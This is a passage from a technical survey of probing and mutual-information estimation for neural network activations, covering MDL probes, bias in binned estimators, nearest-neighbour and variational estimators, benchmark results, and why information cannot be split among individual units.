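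The conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues avoids this by giving the baseline B to both probes. One probe receives the embedding with zeros in place of the activations, and the other receives the embedding and the activations together. The difference between their losses estimates

I_V(T→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,T),

which in this example is 1 bit. For total information, subtracting and conditioning agree whenever the activations determine the baseline. They can disagree for extractable information because a linear reader may be unable to reconstruct the embedding from the activations.

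### Counting the cost of learning

Two probes may reach the same accuracy even if one needed a handful of training examples and the other hundreds of thousands. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that reflects this difference. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If Bob already had Alice's trained probe, the message would need about as many bits as the probe's total cross-entropy on the labels. Since he does not, the total must also include the bits needed to communicate the probe.

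In the online code, Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, from the same starting weights, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

In a message of 1,000 digit labels, the first 100 would take 332 bits. If the probe's average loss is 1.8 bits on the next 100 labels, 1.2 on the following 200 and 0.8 on the last 600, the rest of the message takes 180 + 240 + 480 = 900 bits. The total is 1,232 bits, or 1.23 per label, even if a probe trained on all the data would reach 0.72 on new images. The difference is the extra bits used while the probe is still learning. Subtracting 1.23 instead of 0.72 from the label entropy still gives a valid lower bound on information, on average, but a weaker one. Voita and Titov's other method, the variational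 code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, with fewer bits for weights that need little precision.

They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, using ELMo's layer 0, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its sentence. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. It could score higher on the random tags because they depend only on the word, while a real tag sometimes depends on context that layer 0 lacks. Accuracy therefore suggests that the activations encode random tags better than grammar, but code length suggests the opposite. The online code needed 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

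Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On another part-of-speech dataset, probes reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when random weights replaced the trained ones above layer 0. The online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively. As Belinkov notes, though, description length depends on the probe and the dataset, so reports still need to state both.

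### Can a strong probe learn the task itself?

Pimentel and colleagues called Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy. They argued that if a probe can learn to predict the labels from the activations, the activations contain the information, so there is no reason to restrict the probe. They also objected to penalising memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours probes that are bad at looking things up.

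Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy by rearranging the earlier decomposition:

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y;T) + KL divergence.

Pimentel and colleagues are right that, for a single set of activations, a low expected loss on new examples is always evidence of information, however powerful the probe, because the KL divergence can only add to the loss. But the loss also depends on how close the probe comes to the best possible reader, which matters when comparing sets of activations. If one layer gives a higher loss than another, it may hold less information, or its information may be harder for the probe to learn to read.

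Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that selectivity and gain are nearly the same criterion. If we measure both in cross-entropy, each estimates its target information with an error of the same form, which is the probe's shortfall on the real task minus its shortfall on the control. They concluded that if the controls are perfectly random, the two errors differ only by terms that do not involve the activations.

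The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations, which is not true of Hewitt and Liang's control task, where each word keeps the same tag. The experimental support is also weak. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz regard this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. Those low figures suggest that all these rankings are unstable. The two formulas may nearly agree for an idealised control, but they cannot be relied on to pick the same probe in practice.

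Much of the dispute is resolved once the experimenter states the family of readers. In the earlier interval example, a reader with three thresholds extracts more information than a reader with one, and we can report this without deciding whether the stronger reader "learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues grant that simple probes may reveal how accessible the information is to later parts of a network. Belinkov describes a later proposal to report accuracy for a range of probes, from simple to complex, instead of defending one.

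In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an expressive probe can score well by exploiting noise in activations that contain no relevant information. This should not happen on a large, independent test set, because the expected loss cannot fall below H(Y|T). They suspect that small test sets are the cause, and recommend repeating the experiment with different random seeds and data splits.

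### Probes that read something else

A probe can pass all these tests of generalisation and still be reading a variable that is only correlated with the task variable. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech. For the digit classifier, suppose that even and odd numerals are equally common in a dataset, and that 90% of the even ones have thick strokes and 90% of the odd ones have thin strokes. A unit that records only stroke thickness then carries 0.531 bits about whether the numeral is even. The bound is correct for this dataset, but the same unit carries no information about parity on images where thickness and parity are unrelated. To detect the problem, the experimenter needs images without the correlation, or a conditional probe with stroke thickness as the baseline, because more test images from the original source would have the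 same correlation.

Random labels can help if they follow the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning than with later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

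The paper used two controls for position. One gave all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by identifying the position. The other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that early states succeed more often, but not which states at a given position succeed. The paper scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore does not account for all of their performance, although this control would not rule out a confound that varies among states at the same position, such as problem difficulty.

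## Estimating mutual information directly

A probe's held-out loss gives a lower bound on information but does not show how much more a better probe could extract. Direct estimators try to measure the total information. They are most useful for small sets of units, because a full layer of a language model almost certainly contains all the information about the label that the prompt does. Most direct estimators give neither a guaranteed upper bound nor a guaranteed lower bound. Several tend to overestimate, so a high estimate alone is not evidence that the units are informative.

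### Binning and counting

The simplest method is to put the frequencies from a table of binned activations and labels, like the one Amjad and colleagues used, into the definition of mutual information. Statisticians call the result the plug-in estimate. For several units, a state is one combination of bins, so d units sorted into "low" and "high" have 2^d possible states. (Hintze and Adami count binarised units in this way in a search described later.)

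The plug-in estimate is too high on average. Even if the activations are independent of the label, the frequencies in a finite sample almost never match independence exactly. Mutual information cannot be negative, so these chance mismatches all push the estimate above zero. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the bias from an older result, that the plug-in entropy of a variable with r values is too low by about (r − 1)/(2N) nats for N samples. Mutual information equals H(T) + H(Y) − H(T,Y). With r states and s classes, the joint table has rs cells, so the bias is

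−(r − 1)/(2N) − (s − 1)/(2N) + (rs − 1)/(2N) = (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N).

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. For the 60,000 MNIST training images and ten classes, it gives:

| Binarised units | States | Predicted bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.55 |

The bias is negligible for five units. For ten, it is large enough to matter when comparing sets that differ by a tenth of a bit. For fifteen, the formula gives a bias above 3.32 bits, the entropy of the label. A plug-in estimate cannot exceed the entropy of the observed labels, so the formula no longer describes the actual error.

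Subtracting the predicted bias is known as the Miller–Madow correction. It works well while the bias is small, and Bâ shows that it does not increase the variance in large samples. Other corrections remove more of the bias. In a simulation of neural recordings in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, the plug-in estimate needed about 100 trials per stimulus for every possible response, while two corrected estimates needed about three. If the same ratios held for MNIST, its roughly 6,000 training images per digit would be enough for about 60 states (roughly five binarised units) without correction and about 2,000 states (roughly ten units) with either correction.

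### States that never occur

The bias formula assumes that every state can occur with every class, and that the sample is large enough for all these combinations to appear. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) states the first condition as a minimum probability for every cell of the table. Trained units often violate this condition. For example, if two units are always high or low together, only two of their four possible states occur.

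States with zero probability add nothing to the bias, so the formula overestimates it when many states are impossible. *Describing complex cells in primary visual cortex* therefore bases its correction on the number of bins that contain data. But a state may also be empty because the sample is too small to include it, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the table.

In the extreme case where every image has its own state, the state identifies the image and therefore its label, so the plug-in estimate is the full 3.32 bits. The estimate would be the same for an untrained network or for labels assigned at random. Corrections don't help. With 60,000 occupied states, the formula predicts a bias of 6.49 bits, which would make the corrected estimate −3.17 bits. Correcting each entropy by its own number of occupied cells leaves the estimate at 3.32 bits, because the joint table also has 60,000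 occupied cells and the corrections almost cancel.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) recommends reporting such an estimate with the ratio of occupied states to samples and the share of occupied states that contain only one sample. When the ratio is close to 1, the estimate is unreliable.

*Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) proposes an estimator for cases where one variable has many states and the other has few, as with activation patterns and digit labels. It relies on states that occur at least twice. The information is high if images with the same activation pattern nearly always show the same digit, and low if their labels are as mixed as in the whole dataset. The paper reports very low bias even when repeated states are rare.

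### Bin width and the information-bottleneck dispute

Wider bins reduce the counting bias but discard information. Narrowing the bins can raise the true mutual information with a label only up to the label's entropy, while the true mutual information with a continuous input may grow without limit.

Suppose a tanh unit's activations are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Because the input determines the activation, the information that the binned activation carries about the input equals the binned activation's entropy. Ten equal bins give log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, 100 give 6.64 and 1,000 give 9.97. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) shows that the information between continuous variables is the supremum over all possible binnings. Here the supremum is infinite, so any finite figure depends on the experimenter's choice of bins.

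This problem was central to a dispute over the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation keeps information about the label and discards other information about the input. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby used binned activations to track both kinds of information while small tanh networks trained. They reported that information about the input first rose and then fell, and suggested that this compression helped the networks generalise. In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues argued that the fall came mainly from the tanh function. They reported that it was generally absent in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise.

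As training increases a tanh unit's weights, more of its activations move close to −1 or 1. If half end up in the lowest of the ten bins and half in the highest, the binned entropy falls from 3.32 bits to 1, but the unbinned activations may still distinguish all the same inputs as before. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues argued in 2019 that the measured compression reflected this kind of clustering. They added noise to the activations, which makes the information finite but dependent on the amount of noise.

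Information about the input can diverge, but information about the label cannot exceed the label's entropy. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* summarises the criticisms by Saxe, Goldfeld and their colleagues as showing that information about the label is ill-defined in ReLU networks, which cannot be right as stated because the paper's own inequalities include this bound. An estimate from binned activations, even of information about the label, applies only to those bins, so a report needs to state the bin edges.

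The same paper avoids choosing bins by recording only whether each ReLU unit is on or off, in the measured layer and all the layers below it. For inputs that share a pattern, the network is a single linear function plus a constant. Because the patterns are discrete, their information can be estimated by counting, but deeper networks soon have almost as many patterns as samples. The paper then merges patterns whose linear functions are nearly the same, which requires choosing a tolerance. The patterns can also carry more information than the layer's activations, because different patterns may produce the same activations, or less, because the activations vary within each pattern.

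### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances between samples instead of fixed bins. The best known is KSG, named after Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger. For two continuous variables, it finds each sample's k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space, measuring distance by whichever variable differs more. It then counts how many samples lie closer than that in each variable separately, n_t and n_y, and computes

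I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_t + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large counts. For a discrete label, a variant by Brian Ross is more suitable. It takes each sample, finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same label, and counts the samples of any label within that distance, m. If N_y is the number of samples with that label, then

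I ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(N_y) + ψ(m)].

Consider 10,000 images, 1,000 per numeral, with k = 3. If every image's three nearest neighbours share its label, m is always 3 and the estimate is 2.303 nats, or 3.32 bits. If exactly one image with a different label is always closer than the third-nearest image with the same label, m is 4 and the estimate falls to 2.84 bits. If the activations are unrelated to the label, m averages about 30 and the estimate is close to zero.

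This method works well for a few continuous units and a smooth distribution. A unit with a wide range dominates the distances, so it helps to standardise the activations first. In high dimensions, the nearest neighbours may be too far away to reflect the local density. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, applied KSG to pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information. The estimates were between 1 and 2.8 bits, even with 16,384 samples.

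### Variational bounds

Variational estimators train a neural network, called a critic, to tell real pairs of activations and labels from shuffled ones. The critic gives each pair a score f(t,y). In the formulas below, "real" means an average over pairs as they occur in the data, and "shuffled" an average over pairs whose labels come from randomly chosen other samples. MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, maximises

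I ≥ real average of f − ln(shuffled average of e^f).

NWJ, named after XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan, replaces the logarithm with a simpler term:

I ≥ real average of f − shuffled average of e^(f−1).

The best critic for MINE gives each pair the score ln[p(t,y)/(p(t)p(y))]. In the noisy copy from the first section, a matching activation and label occur together 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, and a mismatched pair 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 times as often. In bits, the scores are 0.848 and −2.322, and their average over real pairs is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531. Half the shuffled pairs match, so the bound's second term is the logarithm of 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, which is zero. The bound therefore equals the true information, 0.531 bits.

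InfoNCE trains the critic to pick the right label out of a batch of K:

I ≥ average over i of ln[e^f(tᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(tᵢ,yⱼ))].

The numerator is one of the K terms in the sum, so the estimate cannot exceed ln K. A batch of 128 allows at most 7 bits, and a batch of 8 allows only 3 bits, which is less than a digit label can carry. Within this limit, InfoNCE is more stable than MINE, whose exponential term depends heavily on rare pairs with very high scores. If the sample misses those pairs, the shuffled average is too low and the estimate is too high.

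These methods add little when the label has only a few classes, because one can then replace the batch in InfoNCE with a sum over all labels, weighted by their frequencies. The fraction inside InfoNCE then becomes a classifier's predicted probability divided by the label's frequency, which gives the probe bound of the previous section. A separate critic is more useful when the task variable is continuous or high-dimensional, such as a whole image.

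### The limit of log N

McAllester and Stratos proved that a lower bound on mutual information that is reliable for every distribution cannot be large with a realistic number of samples. Suppose a method's result is below the true information with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution. Then for N ≥ 50 samples, its result is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. For 60,000 samples, this limit is 27 nats, or 39 bits, even if the true information is thousands of bits.

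The argument resembles the birthday problem. If a variable has an enormous number of equally likely values, a sample of size N will almost certainly contain no repeats. But a variable with only 100N² equally likely values would also produce no repeats about 99.5% of the time. Its entropy is ln(100N²), or about 2 ln N + 4.6 nats. A method that is reliable for this smaller variable cannot report more than that for the larger one, because a sample without repeats doesn't distinguish the two. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to it.

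The limit hardly matters for a digit label, whose 3.32 bits are far below 39. It matters much more for information about the input. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of successive video frames, which share more information the more objects they contain. The number of samples needed for a reliable lower bound grows exponentially with that information. Even with few classes, an estimate can be inaccurate, because the relationship between the activations and the label may be too complicated to learn from the data.

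McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee of a lower bound and estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, each estimated by the cross-entropy of a trained model. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on its entropy, so the difference could be too high or too low, but the estimate can be large without an enormous sample.

### Generative estimators

Generative estimators model the distribution of the activations themselves. A normalizing flow is an invertible network g that turns activations into simple noise, usually Gaussian. The density of the activations then follows from the density of the noise:

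ln p(t) = ln p_noise(g(t)) + ln|det ∂g/∂t|.

The determinant accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses space. For the digit classifier, one could fit a flow to each numeral's activations, combine the ten densities into p(t) = Σ p(y)p(t|y), and average ln[p(t|y)/p(t)] over held-out images. Fitting p(t) with a separate flow is riskier, because independently trained densities may be inconsistent with each other. Flows also require the activations to have a density, and the activations of a ReLU unit that often outputs exactly zero don't have one.

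For two continuous variables, some methods use flows to make each variable Gaussian and then calculate the mutual information from their correlations. For a single pair of scalar variables with correlation ρ, this gives −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats. Invertible transformations of each variable preserve mutual information, so the result is exact if the transformed variables are jointly Gaussian, which making each one Gaussian does not guarantee.

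MINDE uses diffusion models, which gradually add noise to data and learn to reverse the process. To do so, they learn a score, the direction in which the density of the noisy data increases fastest. MINDE compares the score s(t,τ|y) of a model that receives the label with the score s(t,τ) of one that does not, at each noise time τ. If noise enters at a unit rate,

I ≈ ½ ∫ E‖s(t,τ|y) − s(t,τ)‖² dτ.

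If the label is irrelevant, the true scores are the same and the integral is zero. But the difference is squared, so any discrepancy between the learned scores adds to the estimate. With too little data, the estimate can be far too high. On the 500-dimensional problem where KSG gave at most 2.8 bits, Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained 131 bits from one version of MINDE and 412 from another, although the true value was 4 bits.

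### A benchmark with no universal winner

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, July 2026) tests seven estimators to find out which work where. Two use nearest neighbours (KSG and WKL), three are variational (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE), and two are versions of MINDE. One set of tests starts from artificial distributions with known mutual information and makes them harder with invertible transformations. The other pairs real images so that the information they share is known. For example, if two images always show the same numeral and have nothing else in common, their mutual information is the entropy of the numeral.

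The table gives the errors, in nats, for pairs of images that share a class label, which carries 2.3 nats of information. The MNIST tests use raw pixels. The CIFAR-10 tests use small colour photographs in ten classes, each represented by the 16 or 512 numbers that a trained image network outputs. MINDE-C learns the distribution of one variable given the other, and MINDE-J learns their joint distribution.

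| Estimator | MNIST pixels | CIFAR-10, 16 numbers | CIFAR-10, 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | timed out | 0.00 | timed out |
| WKL | timed out | 2.30 | timed out |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | timed out | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.51 | 0.12 | unstable |
| MINDE-J | unstable | 6.50 | unstable |

Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every case. In the artificial tests with one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than variational ones, especially when the information was high, and needed much less computation. Variational estimators worked with as few as 500 samples when the information was low, but they could not reach high values, whereas MINDE could if given enough data. With 64 dimensions and 100,000 training samples, MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats for correlated Gaussian variables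 whose true mutual information was 128 nats. The estimate fell to about 50 nats after each coordinate was rescaled to be uniform, although the rescaling does not change the true information.

The variational methods did far better on the compressed CIFAR-10 images than on raw MNIST pixels, and Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first even for neural estimators. With hidden units, the estimate then applies to the compressed activations, which may hold less information than the originals. The absolute errors may also differ, since the benchmark pairs one image with another, while here one variable is the label. The results favour nearest neighbours for a handful of continuous units and a ten-class label, but a well-trained nonlinear probe is probably better for hundreds of units.

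### Early stopping, subsampling and extrapolation

Abdelaleem and colleagues (2025) give a protocol for telling whether a neural estimate of mutual information is trustworthy when the true value is unknown. They recommend starting with InfoNCE and a critic that compresses each variable to a short list of numbers before comparing them.

The first step is deciding when to stop training. As the critic trains, its estimate on the training data keeps rising, eventually past the true value, while its estimate on the test data rises and then falls sharply. The protocol uses the point where the test estimate peaks, but reports the training estimate there because the test estimate tends to be too low. This differs from usual practice with probes, and the reported value is no longer a lower bound.

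The experimenter then splits the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and repeats the estimate on each part. The experimenter also lengthens the critic's compressed lists until the estimates stop rising. If the average estimate changes linearly with γ, extending the line to γ = 0 gives the value expected from unlimited data.

Extrapolating to γ = 0 can remove counting bias because the predicted bias doubles when the number of images is halved. For ten binarised units, it is 0.11 bits with all 60,000 images and 0.22 bits with half of them. If the full set gives an estimate of 2.11 bits and the halves average 2.22, the line reaches 2.00 at γ = 0. If the relationship is curved, the bias does not follow this pattern, and the protocol drops the smallest subsets. If the relationship is still curved with about five values of γ left, the protocol reports that no reliable estimate is possible.

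In one test on 16,384 pairs of distorted MNIST images, the two images in each pair shared only their numeral. The protocol gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of 3.32. On the 500-dimensional problem, where the true value was 4 bits, it gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples. So few samples were enough because only ten underlying dimensions linked the two variables. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 500 dimensions, even about 100,000 samples were not enough.

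However, a straight line does not guarantee a correct answer. With 16,384 samples of the same ten-dimensional problem, the protocol gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, so the larger sample produced a worse estimate, and its error bar did not include the true value of 4 bits. With another neural estimator, GAN-DIME, the protocol gave 3.51 ± 0.06 bits from a nearly straight line. Abdelaleem and colleagues say that the protocol detects this bias, but the bias is visible only because they knew the true value.

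### Checks to run

The easiest check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including any training. The true information is then zero, so a substantial estimate is a sign of bias. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a study of brain recordings, averaged the estimates from 100 such shuffles and subtracted that average from its original estimate. This subtraction tends to give low estimates when the true information is high, and *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* found that the underestimates can be severe.

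Shuffled labels are safer for detecting bias than for correcting it. Suppose that each of the ten numerals has 100 activation states of its own, for 1,000 states in all. The state determines the numeral, so the plug-in estimate from 60,000 images has almost no bias. Shuffling the labels lets every numeral occur with every state, which fills ten times as many cells and creates a bias of about 0.11 bits. Subtracting this bias from the original estimate would remove real information.

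The next check is to repeat the estimate on random halves and quarters of the data. If the estimate changes by more than the differences the experimenter wants to interpret, the sample is too small for that comparison. A stable estimate can still be wrong, as with GAN-DIME, so the experimenter also needs to test the estimator on a case with known mutual information.

We can build such a case from the real activations by inventing new labels. The network's answer is a function of the hidden activations, so we can use that answer as the label, replacing it with a different digit chosen at random on 10% of images. Given the activations, the remaining uncertainty about the new label is 0.469 + 0.1 × log₂ 9 = 0.786 bits. If the ten answers are equally frequent, the activations hold exactly 3.322 − 0.786 = 2.536 bits of information about the new label.

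This test is easy because the network's output layer already computes its answer from the activations. A harder test can base the new label on whether an even number of four chosen units are high, again flipping it on 10% of images. If even and odd counts are equally common, the true information is 0.531 bits, but each unit may carry none of it on its own. If an estimator gives a value near zero on this test, with the same units and number of images as the real experiment, it could also miss information about the real labels that a similar combination of units carries.

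## Why the total cannot be divided among the units

An experimenter can use a probe or a direct estimator to measure how many bits a set of units carries about a task variable, but there is generally no correct way to divide those bits among the units. Information is not additive across units, it can move between units while the total stays the same, and recorded activations do not show which units the rest of the network uses. A layer of three units is enough to demonstrate all three problems.

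### A layer of three units

Let T and K be independent fair bits. T is the task variable, such as whether a numeral is even. K is an unrelated feature of the image, such as whether the handwriting slants to the right. The layer has these units:

- h₁ = K
- h₂ = K xor T, which is 1 when K and T differ and 0 when they are equal
- h₃ = T on a random 90% of images, and the opposite of T on the rest

The rest of the network outputs h₁ xor h₂. K cancels out, so the output always equals T and the network is right on every image. Ordinary units can compute this, since h₁ xor h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁) when h₁ and h₂ are each 0 or 1.

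h₁ and h₂ together determine T, so they carry 1 bit. Either of them alone is independent of T and h₃, so pairing it with h₃ gives only the 0.531 bits that h₃ carries by itself. All three units together carry 1 bit.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Loss when left out of the set (bits) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Shapley share of the 1-bit total (bits) | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.354 |
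| Network accuracy after zeroing the unit | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first two rows are the quantities defined at the start, and a later paragraph explains the Shapley share. For the last row, the experimenter sets one unit to 0 on every image. With h₁ set to 0, the output is h₂, which equals T only on the half of the images where K is 0. Setting h₃ to 0 doesn't change the output.

The unit h₃ is the most informative on its own, but the network does not use it. Someone who kept only the most informative unit would therefore discard both units that produce the answer.

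The information lost when a unit is left out doesn't always identify the units the network uses, although it does here. Suppose the layer also has a unit h₄ that always equals T, and the network ignores it too. Leaving out any one of the four units now loses no information about T, because either h₄ or the pair h₁ and h₂ still determines it. The second row would be all zeros, even though the network still depends on h₁ and h₂.

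*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives a pair like h₁ and h₂ as a hypothetical case. Bohm and colleagues found such pairs in artificial brains they had evolved to repeat a stream of random bits after various delays. In one brain that did this perfectly, two of the eight memory nodes together predicted the bit from eight steps earlier, but neither predicted it at all alone. Bohm and colleagues compare this to a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key, and say it was common in the brains they evolved.

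### Sums, orderings and Shapley shares

In the three-unit layer, the single-unit values add up to 0.531 bits, although the total is 1. The two noisy copies from the first section err in the other direction: each carries 0.531 bits, which adds up to 1.062, but together they carry only 0.742. Bohm and colleagues write the correction for two units as

I(Y;T₁,T₂) = I(Y;T₁) + I(Y;T₂) − I(T₁;T₂;Y).

The last term is 0.320 bits for the noisy copies, where redundancy makes the sum count some information twice. For h₁ and h₂ it is −1 bit, because the sum misses all of their synergy. Since the term can be negative, it is not an amount of information that some unit holds, so we cannot simply divide it among the units.

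The chain rule gives contributions that add up to the total, but they depend on the order in which one adds the units. This table shows each unit's contribution, in bits, for every order of the three.

| Order | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁, h₃, h₂ | 0 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| h₂, h₁, h₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂, h₃, h₁ | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| h₃, h₁, h₂ | 0 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
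| h₃, h₂, h₁ | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Average | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.354 |

Depending on the order, h₁ contributes nothing, about half a bit, or the whole bit. The last row contains the Shapley shares. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players by averaging each player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined.

Shapley shares always add up to the total, are never negative when the quantity being divided is information, and give interchangeable units equal shares. They are a reasonable convention if each unit must have a single number. But in this layer the largest share goes to h₃, which the network does not use and whose information is entirely available from the other two units.

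The shares also depend on which other units are in the set. Suppose we add an exact copy of h₃ to the layer, and no later unit uses the copy's output. The network computes the same answer and the total is still 1 bit, but h₃'s share of 0.354 bits becomes a combined 0.443 bits for h₃ and its copy, and the shares of h₁ and h₂ each fall from 0.323 to 0.279 bits.

The calculation is expensive as well, because it needs the information in every subset. The 20-unit digit classifier has 1,048,576 subsets, and many of them are too large for accurate estimates by counting. (One can also divide a network's performance into Shapley shares, which requires ablation.)

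### Moving information between units

The total information in a set of units stays the same under any invertible change of their activations, discrete or continuous. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) notes this invariance for mutual information generally, and it follows from applying the data processing inequality in both directions. The information in each unit, however, can change completely.

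In the three-unit layer, we can replace h₂ with h₁ xor h₂ and leave h₁ unchanged. This is invertible because applying it twice restores the original. The first two units are now K and T instead of K and K xor T. Together they still carry 1 bit, but the second now carries all of it alone, so there is no longer any synergy.

Even a simple rotation can redistribute information among units, as a continuous example shows. Let T be a Gaussian variable with variance 1. One unit is h₁ = T + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The other unit, h₂, is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. For a Gaussian signal in Gaussian noise, the information is ½ log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance) bits. So h₁ carries ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits about T, h₂ carries none, and together they carry 0.5 bits.

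Now rotate the two activations by 45 degrees:

g₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and g₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

In each of the new units, the part that comes from T has variance ½ and the noise still has variance 1. Each therefore carries ½ log₂ 1.5 = 0.29 bits. After a rotation by angle θ, the two units carry ½ log₂(1 + cos²θ) and ½ log₂(1 + sin²θ) bits.

| Rotation | First unit alone (bits) | Second unit alone (bits) | Both units (bits) |
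|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The other measures change too. At 0 degrees, leaving out the first unit loses 0.5 bits and leaving out the second loses nothing. At 45 degrees, leaving out either unit loses 0.21 bits. The Shapley shares go from 0.5 and 0 bits to 0.25 bits each.

A linear reader performs equally well before and after the rotation, because it can adjust its weights to undo it. The next layer can do the same, since any weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ can also be computed from g₁ and g₂ with different weights. The two versions of the network can therefore give the same answer to every input, and the two units together carry the same total information and the same linearly extractable information in both. However, a single unit carries all the information in one version, while it is spread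 evenly across the two units in the other. We therefore cannot work out from the total how much each unit carries, even if we measure the total perfectly.

### What the later weights read

Suppose a second network has the same three units, with the same activations on every image, but outputs h₃ instead of h₁ xor h₂. It is right 90% of the time. Zeroing h₁ or h₂ doesn't change its accuracy, but zeroing h₃ reduces it to 50%.

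The files of labels and activations from the two networks are identical, so any information measure computed from them has the same value for both networks. This includes the first three rows of the earlier table and any measure invented later. But the two networks use entirely different units, because they have different weights above the layer, and the files do not contain those weights.

Recording the outputs too would distinguish these two networks, because only one of them makes mistakes, but this does not always work. Amjad and colleagues describe two units that have the same activation for every input, so either can replace the other if one adjusts the outgoing weights. A network that uses only the first unit and a network that uses only the second then produce the same activations and outputs on every image. Finding out which unit such a network uses therefore requires an intervention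 or an inspection of the weights, even when the outputs are recorded.

Bohm and colleagues encountered this problem in their evolved brains, where one set of nodes may cause a later state while another set only mirrors the first and predicts that state equally well. They could resolve some cases by checking the connections, since a set with no path to the output cannot be the cause.

### Partial information decomposition

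Instead of giving each unit one number, we can divide the total according to how someone could obtain it. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed this approach, now known as partial information decomposition, or PID. For two units, the total has four parts, or atoms: redundant information R, which either unit supplies; unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one of them supplies; and synergistic information S, which requires both. The atoms satisfy

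I(Y;T₁) = R + U₁
I(Y;T₂) = R + U₂
I(Y;T₁,T₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

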